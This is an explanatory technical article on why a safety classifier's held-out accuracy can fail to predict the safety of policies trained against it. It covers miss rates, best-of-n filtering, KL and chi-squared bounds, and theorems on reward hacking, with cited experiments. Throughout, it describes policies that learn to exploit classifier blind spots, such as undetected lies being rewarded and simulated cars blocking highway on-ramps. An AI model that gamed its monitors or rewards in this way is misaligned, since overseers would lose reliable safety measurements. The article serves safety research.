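# Does a safety classifier's held-out accuracy predict the safety of policies trained against it?

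## What does held-out accuracy measure, and what does it mean to train a policy against a classifier?

A safety classifier is a learned model that labels an output, situation or action as safe or as a violation of some rule. One classifier might detect instructions for building a weapon in a chatbot's replies, while another might use a robot's position and speed to estimate whether it will collide with something. Developers use these classifiers to monitor finished AI systems. They also use them during training, where the classifier's labels determine which behaviour the system learns.

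Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 labelled outputs that were not used to build it, and it labels 97.7% of them correctly. The developer then trains a language model to write replies that this classifier passes, and wants to know how safe the trained model will be. The 97.7% measures the classifier's accuracy on those 1,000 outputs, not the safety of the trained model, which did not exist when the test took place.

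The system being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. A policy is a rule that turns a situation into an action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat, whose policy might be to switch the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F and off otherwise. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole reply. For each prompt, the policy gives a probability distribution over replies, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next.

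A developer trains a classifier on most of the available labelled examples, the *training set*, and keeps the rest, the *held-out set*, only for scoring, since a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, produced 100,000 labelled comparisons and held out 10% of them. Their models were reward models, which are similar to classifiers but give each output a score instead of a verdict. A reward model's accuracy is usually the share of output pairs it ranks in the right order. Guessing gets 50%, and Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the usual maximum on held-out data at 60–75%.

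Each experiment also needs a *gold judge*, the evaluator that researchers treat as the truth about what counts as a violation. Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge and trained smaller models on its labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does the same with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. A gold judge is easier to obtain in simulation. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), each simulated environment has a hidden true constraint that the researchers use only for evaluation. A gold judge can still be wrong. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to decide which replies were deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the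 time.

### Counting the errors

Say that 100 of the developer's 1,000 held-out outputs are violations. The classifier misses 5 of them and raises 18 false alarms. A table of this kind is a confusion matrix:

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 113 | 887 | 1,000 |

Four numbers follow from it.

- Accuracy is the share of correct labels: (95 + 882) / 1,000 = 97.7%.
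- The miss rate is the share of violations that the classifier passes: 5 / 100 = 5%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that it flags: 18 / 900 = 2%.
- The miss frequency is the share of all outputs that are violations the classifier passes: 5 / 1,000 = 0.5%. It equals the violation rate times the miss rate, here 10% × 5%.

Accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally among the 23 errors. A classifier with 23 misses and no false alarms would also reach 97.7%, yet it would let through nearly a quarter of the violations. One that passed everything would still score 90%. Misses matter more for safety, while false alarms tend to make a policy overcautious, so some researchers work on the misses directly. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), a study of robot control from camera images, calibrates the constraint classifier on held-out violations alone and tightens its threshold according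 to how far those violations land on the safe side.

Many papers report an F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged outputs that are violations, here 95 of 113) with recall (the share of violations that are flagged, here 95 of 100). The example classifier's F1 is 89.2%. F1 does not count the 882 safe outputs that the classifier correctly passes, so a large number of easy safe cases cannot inflate it. It still combines misses and false alarms into one figure.

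All these numbers also depend on who labelled the data. Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers for language models, sorts text into safe, unsafe and "controversial", and users can count controversial text as either safe or unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), counting it as unsafe raises the 4-billion-parameter version's F1 from 76.3 to 90.8 on one set of prompts, Aegis, and lowers it from 82.8 to 69.5 on another, ToxicChat. Held-out accuracy measures agreement with the people who labelled the test set, and the labellers of these two sets drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

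### "False positive" means opposite things

A false positive is a case that a classifier wrongly puts in its positive class. Research fields disagree about which class is positive, so the term can mislead readers of this literature.

Papers differ in what they count as a false positive. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot safety, treats "feasible", meaning safe, as positive, so its false-positive rate is the share of unsafe steps that the classifier passed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the programs that grade language models' answers during training, where a false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward. Cundy and Gleave treat deception as positive, so their false positive is an honest reply that the lie detector flags.

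| Work | "False positive" means | Rate in the example above |
|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues (robot safety) | Miss | 5% |
| Gupta and Joshi (answer checking) | Miss | 5% |
| Cundy and Gleave (lie detection) | False alarm | 2% |

Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model checker with a 33.6% false-positive rate on a set of maths problems, which means that it accepted about a third of the wrong answers. In Cundy and Gleave's usage, the same rate would mean that a detector accuses about a third of honest replies of lying. The meaning of "false negative" reverses too. The terms "miss rate" and "false-alarm rate" avoid this ambiguity.

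### Four ways a classifier enters training

Training a policy against a classifier means using a training process that favors outputs the classifier classifies as safe. Developers do this in four main ways.

The classifier can supply a penalty in the reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase. Qwen3Guard's developers tried this on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In their simplest version, the policy earns 1 when the classifier judges both its reasoning and its final reply safe, and 0 otherwise. A policy can earn that reward by refusing every request, so they also built a hybrid in which a second model scores helpfulness. That score is the reward unless the classifier does not judge the text safe, which caps the reward at −10, or detects a refusal, which caps it at −5. An unsafe response that the classifier misses keeps its full helpfulness score.

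It can also act as *a constraint*. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to mark question-and-answer pairs as safe only if they posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and to rank replies separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. From the harm data they trained a cost model, whose score should be positive for harmful replies and negative for harmless ones. The policy then has to solve a constrained problem:

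maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's reply, r is the learned helpfulness score, c is the learned cost, τ is the cost limit, and E is the average over prompts and replies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the problem in this form, with an extra term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every reply, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead. This lets some replies exceed the limit if enough others score well below it.

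They solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, which turns the constraint into a penalty on cost with an adjustable weight λ. Training alternates between improving the policy on reward minus λ times cost and updating λ. The weight grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. Because the limit applies to the cost model's predictions, a policy can satisfy it fully and still do harm wherever those predictions are wrong.

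A *filter* screens actions after the policy has proposed them. In the method of Keswani and colleagues, the policy proposes 16 actions at each step. A hazard critic, a learned model that estimates the worst violation that would follow each action, discards those it predicts will break the constraint, and the robot takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If the critic rejects all 16, the robot takes the one the critic rates least hazardous. Keswani and colleagues note that this reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them, because the critic has to correctly identify a safe action when one is available.

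Finally, the classifier can be *a labeller of training data*. Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on 5% of a dataset of truthful and deceptive replies and used it to help label the rest. They assigned −1 to a lie that the detector caught, 1 to a truthful reply and 2 to an undetected lie. The undetected lie scores highest because it represents human raters preferring a pleasing falsehood when nothing warns them about it. Under these values, an undetected lie is preferred to the truth in about 73% of comparisons. The detector has no other role in their training process, but the lies it misses still reach the policy as examples of good replies. In control tasks, a classifier can be used in a similar way to clean the data. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* removes every recorded step that the learned constraint marks as unsafe,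 then trains the policy on the remainder.

### How hard the policy pushes

How much a classifier's errors matter depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how far training or selection pushes the policy towards outputs that the classifier scores highly.

The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n outputs, scores them all and keeps the top one. It needs no training, and the policy and selection step together behave like a new policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that a larger n raises both the score and the risk of reward hacking, where the score rises without an improvement in the quality it is meant to measure.

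In policy-gradient training, the policy produces outputs, the classifier or reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This training is *on-policy* because each round uses fresh outputs from the current policy. GRPO, the variant that Cundy and Gleave use, draws a group of replies to each prompt and judges each reply relative to its group. Over many rounds, the policy can reach outputs that it would almost never have produced at the start, which best-of-n with a modest n cannot do.

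Most developers put a brake on this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The usual brake is a KL penalty, and the objective becomes

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the trained policy's outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. A larger β keeps the trained policy closer to the starting policy.

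KL is also a measure of optimisation pressure. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried. They warn against using KL to compare different methods, since reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for a similar effect. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially while raising KL only slightly, so a low KL is weak evidence of safety.

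### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The developer with the 97.7% classifier could be asking about three things: the classifier's accuracy on old data, its accuracy on the trained policy's own outputs, or the policy's true violation rate. Lambert and Calandra describe the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation as "numerically decoupled". Developers train and score each separately, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that when one score improves, the others will too.

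After training, the developer in the example draws 1,000 new outputs and has a gold judge check them. The judge finds 30 violations. The classifier passes 27 of these and flags 10 safe outputs by mistake, so its accuracy is 96.3%, hardly lower than before. The true violation rate has fallen from 10% to 3%, but the miss rate has risen from 5% to 90% and the miss frequency from 0.5% to 2.7%. A developer who counted only the classifier's 13 flags would conclude that the policy was safer than it is.

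Conversely, a policy trained against a mediocre classifier can be safe, at least where the rest of the training method also constrains the policy. Keswani and colleagues checked their hazard critic on the steps that the trained policies took, counting a step as unsafe if a violation followed at any later point in the episode. On a simulated swimming task, the critic wrongly flagged 20.3% of safe steps, and the policy committed no violations in 20,000 steps. On a drone task, the critic missed 25.7% of unsafe steps, yet the policy's average cost stayed within the benchmark's limit.

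Measuring a policy's true violation rate requires a judge other than the classifier it was trained against, and the result still depends on which judge is used. Qwen3Guard's developers therefore kept their own classifier out of the final safety evaluation and used two other models to score the policy trained with the hybrid reward. When the policy answered without a reasoning step, WildGuard, another safety classifier, rated 98.1% of its replies safe, while Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, rated 86.5% safe. The policy's violation rate is therefore 1.9% or 13.5%, a gap wider than many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

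Gupta and Joshi found that almost all the error rates in the studies they surveyed came from a fixed set of outputs, although training changes which outputs the checker has to judge. They recommend measuring misses and false alarms separately on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the one the policy is learning to raise.

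## Why can a classifier that is accurate on held-out data fail on the policy it trains?

Held-out accuracy is an average over outputs that developers collected before training. In the running example, the classifier mislabels 23 of 1,000 such outputs, including 5 violations that it misses. Training pushes the policy toward outputs that the classifier passes and that also earn a high task reward, so an output that almost never appeared in the test set can become the policy's usual behaviour.

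Violations that the classifier misses often earn high reward, because safety rules tend to forbid things that would help with the task. A complete answer to a dangerous question scores better on helpfulness than a refusal. A robot arm that passes close to a person's hand may reach the cup sooner. The penalty cancels this extra reward if the classifier flags the output, but if the classifier misses it, the policy keeps the reward and learns to produce more outputs like it.

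Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true goal was a short total commute, and the proxy reward was average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed alone learned to block the highway on-ramps, so the cars already on the highway went fast while those on the ramps never arrived. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a sample of normal driving would not have exposed the flaw. In four other settings, including simulated insulin dosing and a language model trained on a learned reward, Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the proxy correlated with the true reward under the starting policy but not under the optimised one.

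### Filtering alone

The mildest way to use a classifier is as a filter, sampling again whenever it flags an output. In the example, 887 outputs pass and 5 of them are violations, so filtering cuts the violation rate from 10% to 0.56%. Further sampling cannot lower it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument about programs that a language model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. However many attempts the model gets, its error rate stays at the share of wrong programs among those that pass.

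The share of passing outputs that are violations depends on the policy as well as the classifier. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models wrote more programs that passed a short set of tests and failed a longer one. With the example's error rates, if the starting policy violated the rule 30% of the time instead of 10%, 2.1% of the outputs that pass would be violations. On a prompt where 90% of replies are violations, the figure would be 31%.

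Such prompts also need the most attempts, about seven on average before anything passes, so resampling runs longest on the prompts where it is riskiest. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

### Keeping the best output that passes

A common pipeline goes one step further. It draws n outputs, discards those that the classifier flags, and returns the remaining one with the highest task reward. Suppose that missed violations always earn more than any safe output. One missed violation among the n draws is then enough to win. Each independent draw is a missed violation with probability 0.5%, so all n draws avoid one with probability 0.995^n, and the chance of returning a violation is

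1 − 0.995^n

The pipeline returns a violation 5% of the time at n = 10 draws, 39% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 1,000. With 22 or more draws, it returns violations more often than the starting policy does with no filter. The classifier has not changed, and it is still 97.7% accurate on fresh draws from the starting policy.

(Here n counts outputs before filtering. If n counted only those that pass, the chance per output would be 0.56%, and the result at n = 100 would be 43%.)

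*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this pipeline and splits the failure into two parts. Contamination is the share of violations that get through the filter, and amplification is the extra weight that ranking by reward then gives them. The paper constructs a case in which missed violations have probability ε and derives the formula above with ε in place of 0.5%. As ε approaches zero, so do the average errors of both the safety model and the reward model, but about 3/ε draws still give a 95% chance of returning a violation. In the example, that is 600 draws.

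The risk can differ greatly between classifiers of equal accuracy. On 100,000 outputs, the classifier in the running example (A) misses 500 violations and raises 1,800 false alarms. A second classifier (B), with a miss rate of 0.1% and a false-alarm rate of 2.54%, misses 10 and raises 2,286. Both are 97.7% accurate.

| Outputs drawn (n) | A, if misses earn the most | B, if misses earn the most | A, if misses earn no more than safe outputs |
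|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.56% |
| 100 | 39% | 1% | 0.56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10% | 0.56% |

B allows about 50 times as many draws as A at the same risk, but it makes the policy slightly more cautious. A developer would struggle to confirm B's advantage with a test set of 1,000 outputs. B would probably miss nothing in that set, but a classifier with a miss frequency of 0.3% would also have a 5% chance of missing nothing. With that miss frequency, the best of 100 draws would be a violation 26% of the time.

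### When violations do not pay

The steep rise depends on missed violations scoring highest. If they score no differently from safe outputs, the pipeline in effect picks at random among the outputs that pass, and the risk stays near 0.56% however many outputs it draws. If they always score lower, drawing more outputs makes the policy safer, because the pipeline selects a violation only when no safe output passes. This happens 0.12% of the time at n = 2 and 0.02% at n = 3.

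Most real cases fall between these, and Wachi and colleagues show that the outcome depends on which outputs the reward ranks highest. Suppose only one in ten of A's missed violations outscores every safe output that passes. The risk is then at least 5% at n = 100 and 39% at n = 1,000, and it still approaches certainty as n grows. If instead some safe outputs outscore every missed violation, the risk eventually falls to zero. When scoring errors are normally distributed, a wider spread of errors on missed violations than on safe outputs is enough for the missed violations to eventually outscore the safe outputs as n grows. In their experiments, missed violations became more likely to outrank every safe candidate as the number of draws grew, and this drove the rise in violations returned.

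Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, measured an in-between case on simulated robot arms. At each decision, the policy proposed N short action sequences, and a second simulator predicted whether each would break a safety constraint. They deliberately added errors to the second simulator, such as 10 centimetres of noise in object positions. They then chose the sequence with the highest task score among those predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that ended in a violation the simulator had failed to predict rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

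Fifteen times as many candidates thus produced only 1.7 times as many misses. The increase is real but far from the worst case, probably because many missed violations did not outscore the safe alternatives. Search also helped a little overall. With selection on a weighted sum of safety and task scores, going from 1 candidate to 75 lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1% across 60 task cases and three kinds of simulator error. With an error-free simulator, the share fell to 4.5%, so the errors eliminated about four-fifths of the possible safety gain.

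In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off for reward models in general. They measure a reward model's error as the mean squared error ε² over the starting policy's outputs. Their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good policy has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good output. The other grows as √(n·ε²), because more draws are also more likely to include rare outputs on which the reward model errs. They prove that the loss is about that large in some cases. The same average error can therefore be harmless at n = 4 but cause a large loss at n = 4,000.

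### How much can the miss frequency rise?

Even without knowing which violations pay, a developer can put a ceiling on the damage. Let e be the miss frequency under the starting policy, which is 0.5% for classifier A. Best-of-n returns one of its n draws, so it can return a missed violation only if at least one of the draws is a missed violation. The probability of that is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities:

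miss frequency after best-of-n ≤ n · e

For A, the ceiling is 5% at n = 10, almost the same as the exact worst case of 4.9%. At n = 100, the ceiling is 50% and the exact worst case is 39%. From n = 200 onward, the ceiling is 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. For B, the ceiling is 1% at n = 100 and reaches 100% at n = 10,000.

The ceiling also follows from how best-of-n changes each output's probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution. When scores have no ties, best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by n · P^(n−1), where P is the share of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher. This form of the result appears in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). An output at the top of the ranking becomes n times as likely, which is the largest possible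 increase. With n = 10, an output in the middle becomes about 50 times less likely.

Policy-gradient training has no such cap. Developers usually limit its KL divergence from the starting policy instead, and a different bound applies to that. Call the divergence D, using natural logarithms, and let p be the miss frequency after training. Now sort all outputs into two bins, missed violations and everything else. Merging outputs into bins can only bring two distributions closer together, so the divergence between the binned versions is at most D:

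p log(p/e) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − e)) ≤ D

Two facts simplify the left side. The sum p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) is never less than −log 2, and −(1 − p) log(1 − e) is never negative. What remains is p log(1/e) − log 2 ≤ D, which rearranges to

p ≤ (D + log 2) / log(1/e)

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) contains this derivation and extends it to averages over many pairs of distributions, so the bound also holds on average over prompts.

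For A with D = 1, the bound is (1 + 0.69)/5.30, or 32%. Solving the unsimplified inequality numerically gives 30%, so the simplification adds little. A policy can reach 30% by making all missed violations more likely by the same factor and everything else less likely. The miss frequency can therefore rise from 0.5% to 30% with a KL divergence of only 1.

Best-of-n is much safer at the same KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that the usual formula for its divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. For n = 6 the bound is 0.96, and best-of-6 cannot raise A's miss frequency above 3%.

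The KL bound is often too loose to use. At D = 0 the policy has not changed and its miss frequency is still 0.5%, but the bound is 13%, and it reaches 100% at D = 4.6. A better classifier also lowers the bound very little, because the bound depends on e only through its logarithm. B misses one-fiftieth as many violations as A, but its bound at D = 1 is still 18%.

Some researchers prefer to limit the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily than KL divergence does. *Fano's inequality for random variables* also gives the corresponding bound, p ≤ e + √(e·χ²). With χ² = 1, the bound is 7.6% for A and 1% for B, so here the better classifier gives a much stronger guarantee. In practice, the gain over KL can be small. In the language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, the starting policy had a true reward of 16.4. Training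 without a penalty lowered it to 9.2, while training with the best KL and chi-squared penalties raised it to 16.8 and 16.9 respectively. Wachi and colleagues point out that staying close to the starting distribution limits amplification but does not reduce the violations that the filter already lets through.

All these bounds require e for the starting policy on the prompts that will be used to train it. A held-out set written by people or generated by another model may have a very different miss frequency.

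### Small errors over long episodes

A classifier judges a chatbot's reply once, but a robot or software agent may take hundreds of actions during a task, and the classifier could miss a violation in any of them. Suppose an agent commits a missed violation on 0.1% of its steps, independently from step to step. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one missed violation is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a rate of about 0.001% per step.

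Real misses are not independent. Khattar and colleagues found that they recur within episodes, and that the number of episodes with two or more grew with N for all three kinds of simulator error. Clustering puts the same average number of violations into fewer episodes. The 63% therefore overestimates how many episodes contain a violation, and those that do contain more violations on average.

The effects of selection and episode length also multiply. At B's miss frequency of 0.01% per proposed action, an agent that generates one proposal per step has a 10% chance of at least one missed violation in 1,000 independent steps. If the agent chooses the highest-scoring of 16 proposals at each step, as in the robot method of Keswani and colleagues, and missed violations always score highest, the chance rises to 80%.

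These calculations assume that the agent keeps meeting the same kinds of situation, but a trained policy may not. In the insulin simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues compared a starting policy with one that was slightly more likely to give a little less insulin at each step. Over time, the simulated patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. A classifier tested on the old range of glucose levels would have had few examples from the new one. The KL divergence of a whole episode reflects this drift because it adds up the divergences of the separate steps. At 0.01 per step, it reaches 10 over 1,000 steps, and the KL bound is then useless for both A and B.

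### Is some exploitable error inevitable?

The discussion above assumes that the classifier makes errors a policy can exploit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such errors must exist. It calls a true reward and a proxy reward *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, one policy scores higher on the proxy while the other scores higher on the true reward. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

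*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies the same question for world models, which predict the state that will follow an action and let an agent plan without acting. A world model is *exploitable* if it ranks one policy above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. The main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. On such a set, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does, or either the model or the environment gives them all the same value.

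The proof can be pictured by treating each policy as a point on a map and its value as the height of the ground there. The real environment gives one landscape and the world model another. If the steepest uphill directions differ anywhere in the open region, some small step goes up in one landscape and down in the other, so the world model misranks the policies at the two ends of that step. If the directions agree throughout the region, however small it is, they agree everywhere, because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities. The two landscapes then rank all policies the same way.

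The theorem holds even if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that an imperfect but unhackable reward always exists, under a mild condition that the 2026 paper adds to correct their statement. The 2026 paper found no matching guarantee for world models and leaves open whether one exists.

A relaxed definition rescues something. Call a world model ε-exploitable only if there is a pair of policies on which it and reality disagree by more than ε each way. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities for any state and action. The paper then derives a safe horizon, the longest planning horizon at which no reversal larger than ε can occur:

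H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

A simpler sufficient condition is a horizon below √(ε/δ). With δ = 0.001 and ε = 1, the exact formula gives a safe horizon of about 33 steps. At 1,000 steps, the same model error allows reversals of up to about 500, half of the highest possible total reward. The exact formula is tight because there is a case, constructed in the paper, that violates the guarantee as soon as the horizon exceeds H.

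Only part of this carries over to safety classifiers, because they do not predict the next state. When a classifier's verdict serves as the reward, the relevant result is the paper's corollary on reward functions, which is the same as the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. That theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, which holds for replies of limited length. Its requirement that the set of policies contain an open subset of all policies is harder to meet. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompt and reply, so the set of policies it can represent need not contain such a subset. The theorem then does not guarantee that this set includes a misranked pair, though one could exist. The result on world models applies more directly to systems like the one that Khattar and colleagues tested, where the safety verdict comes from a simulator's prediction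 of what an action will do.

The safe horizon's numbers do not carry over to rewards, but its proof suggests a similar bound. If the classifier's reward is never wrong by more than η at any step, then no policy's total reward can be wrong by more than η times the horizon, and no reversal can be larger than that. If a pass-or-fail classifier misses even one possible violation, its error there is 1, so η = 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Held-out accuracy is not enough to establish bounds of this kind, because they depend on the largest error anywhere and accuracy measures only the average.

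A misranked pair of policies can also be harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that a pass-or-fail reward is hackable when true safety is a matter of degree. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 1 and a classifier correctly passes everything above 0.3. A policy whose outputs are half 1.0 and half 0.2 averages 0.6 but fails half the time, while a policy whose outputs are all 0.4 never fails. The classifier prefers the second policy even though its average safety is lower, so the pair counts as hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because training may never move from the better policy to the worse one.

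Laidlaw and colleagues also find the definition too restrictive. They instead define hacking as optimisation that leaves a policy with lower true reward than the policy it started from. If the true reward measures only safety, best-of-n with classifier A counts as hacking in the worst case from 22 draws onward, while with classifier B it takes more than 1,000 draws.

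## How closely does reward-model accuracy track the policy that results?

The calculations so far describe what a policy could do with a classifier's errors. To see what policies usually do, researchers need to optimise a policy against each of many scoring models of differing accuracy, then compare the results using a gold judge. They have mostly run this experiment with reward models. More accurate reward models tend to produce better policies, but the correlation was about 0.75 in one controlled experiment and below 0.4, sometimes below zero, among publicly available reward models.

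### How reward models compare with safety classifiers

A policy can exploit a reward model's errors much as it exploits a safety classifier's. But a reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, whereas a classifier's is the share of single outputs it labels correctly.

Given one violation and one safe output, classifier A (5% miss rate, 2% false-alarm rate) flags only the violation 93.1% of the time (0.95 × 0.98), gives both the same label 6.8% of the time, and flags only the safe output 0.1% of the time. That 93.1% is far above the usual reward-model accuracy of 60–75%, but reward models have a harder task. Many of their pairs contain two acceptable replies that differ slightly in quality, and human raters often disagree about which is better.

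Another difference is that reward-model experiments usually report the average quality of the policy's replies, while a safety developer wants to know how often the policy commits a violation. Average quality can rise while rare violations become more common. The experiments below are therefore good evidence on whether accuracy predicts the result of training, but weaker evidence on the true violation rate.

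### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, Llama-3-instruct. They had about 112,000 labelled comparisons and flipped a different share of the training labels for each reward model. They then optimised a policy against each one.

Wen and colleagues also used each of the ten reward models in turn as the gold judge, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it. This gave 90 pairs of judge and substitute from only ten policies. For each pair, they compared the substitute's accuracy, meaning how often it ranked replies as the judge did, with the judge's score for the substitute's policy.

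They call their measure of the policy the *normalised drop ratio*:

NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

J is a policy's average score from the gold judge, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the substitute, and π\* is the policy optimised in the same way against the gold judge. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. If π\* gains 2 points over π₀ and π gains 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means π scores as well as π\*, and a negative ratio means π scores lower than π₀.

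Wen and colleagues used best-of-n optimisation with n = 1,280, which required about 35 million sampled replies. They also ran PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, without a KL penalty. The prompts came from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models that covers chat, code, mathematics and safety.

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between accuracy and NDR, all prompts | 0.753 | 0.610 |
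| How often the more accurate of two reward models gave the better policy | 83% | 73% |
| Rank correlation, safety prompts only | 0.687 | 0.533 |

The rank correlations are Spearman coefficients, which are 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The percentages follow from Kendall's tau, a second coefficient from the same experiment, which is based on how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order.

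Accuracy therefore helps predict the resulting policy, more so for best-of-n than for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to best-of-n being the more local and stable method. But reward models of similar accuracy still produced policies with quite different ratios, and the most accurate reward model did not always produce the best policy. The reciprocal of its policy's rank, which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second, averaged 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

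The safety row is the part of this experiment most relevant to safety classifiers. Safety accuracy predicted safety results about as well as accuracy on difficult chat prompts did; the correlations for difficult chat were 0.705 for best-of-n and 0.521 for PPO. Under PPO, safety accuracy correlated more strongly with results on ordinary chat (0.611) than with results on safety prompts (0.533). Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO training, which weakens the link between accuracy in a category and behaviour in that category.

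The correlations in the table are probably higher than a developer should expect in practice, because the reward models in the main experiment differed in accuracy only through flipped labels. Random flips degrade a reward model's judgement fairly evenly, while a real safety classifier is more likely to fail on a particular kind of output that its training data did not cover. Evenly spread errors give the policy less to exploit.

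Wen and colleagues also tested two other ways of varying the reward models, using only best-of-n. In one test the reward models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and in the other they were trained on different amounts of data. The correlation was significantly lower in the second test, possibly because those reward models were too similar in accuracy to tell apart.

### Which test set predicts best?

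In one test, the same group measured the reward model's accuracy on replies from the policy it would be used to optimise, to see whether this would better predict the resulting policy. Compared with RewardBench's original mixture of replies from many models, the correlation fell from 0.753 to 0.644 for best-of-n and rose from 0.610 to 0.648 for PPO. The replies came from the starting policy, however, so they could not show how the reward model would judge the replies that the policy learned to write later.

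The quality of the replies in the test pairs mattered more than which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues ranked many replies to each prompt by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-n when the pairs compared a middle-ranked reply with a bottom-ranked one, and for PPO when they compared a top-ranked reply with a middle-ranked one. PPO pushes the policy further, so more of its training involves replies near the top, where the reward model has to rank them correctly.

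A developer testing a safety classifier for use in PPO could draw a similar lesson. Accuracy on easy cases, such as telling an obvious refusal from an obvious violation, may predict little about how training will turn out. The more informative cases are those the policy will produce once it has learned to satisfy the classifier.

Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts so that they no longer matched the prompts used for optimisation. As the share of reworded prompts grew, the correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy performance kept falling under PPO. It was less sensitive to rewording under best-of-n.

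Going from two replies per prompt to five raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. For a fixed total number of replies, having more replies per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. Comparing more replies requires more labels. For a fixed number of labels, extra replies still helped with best-of-n but did not help significantly with PPO.

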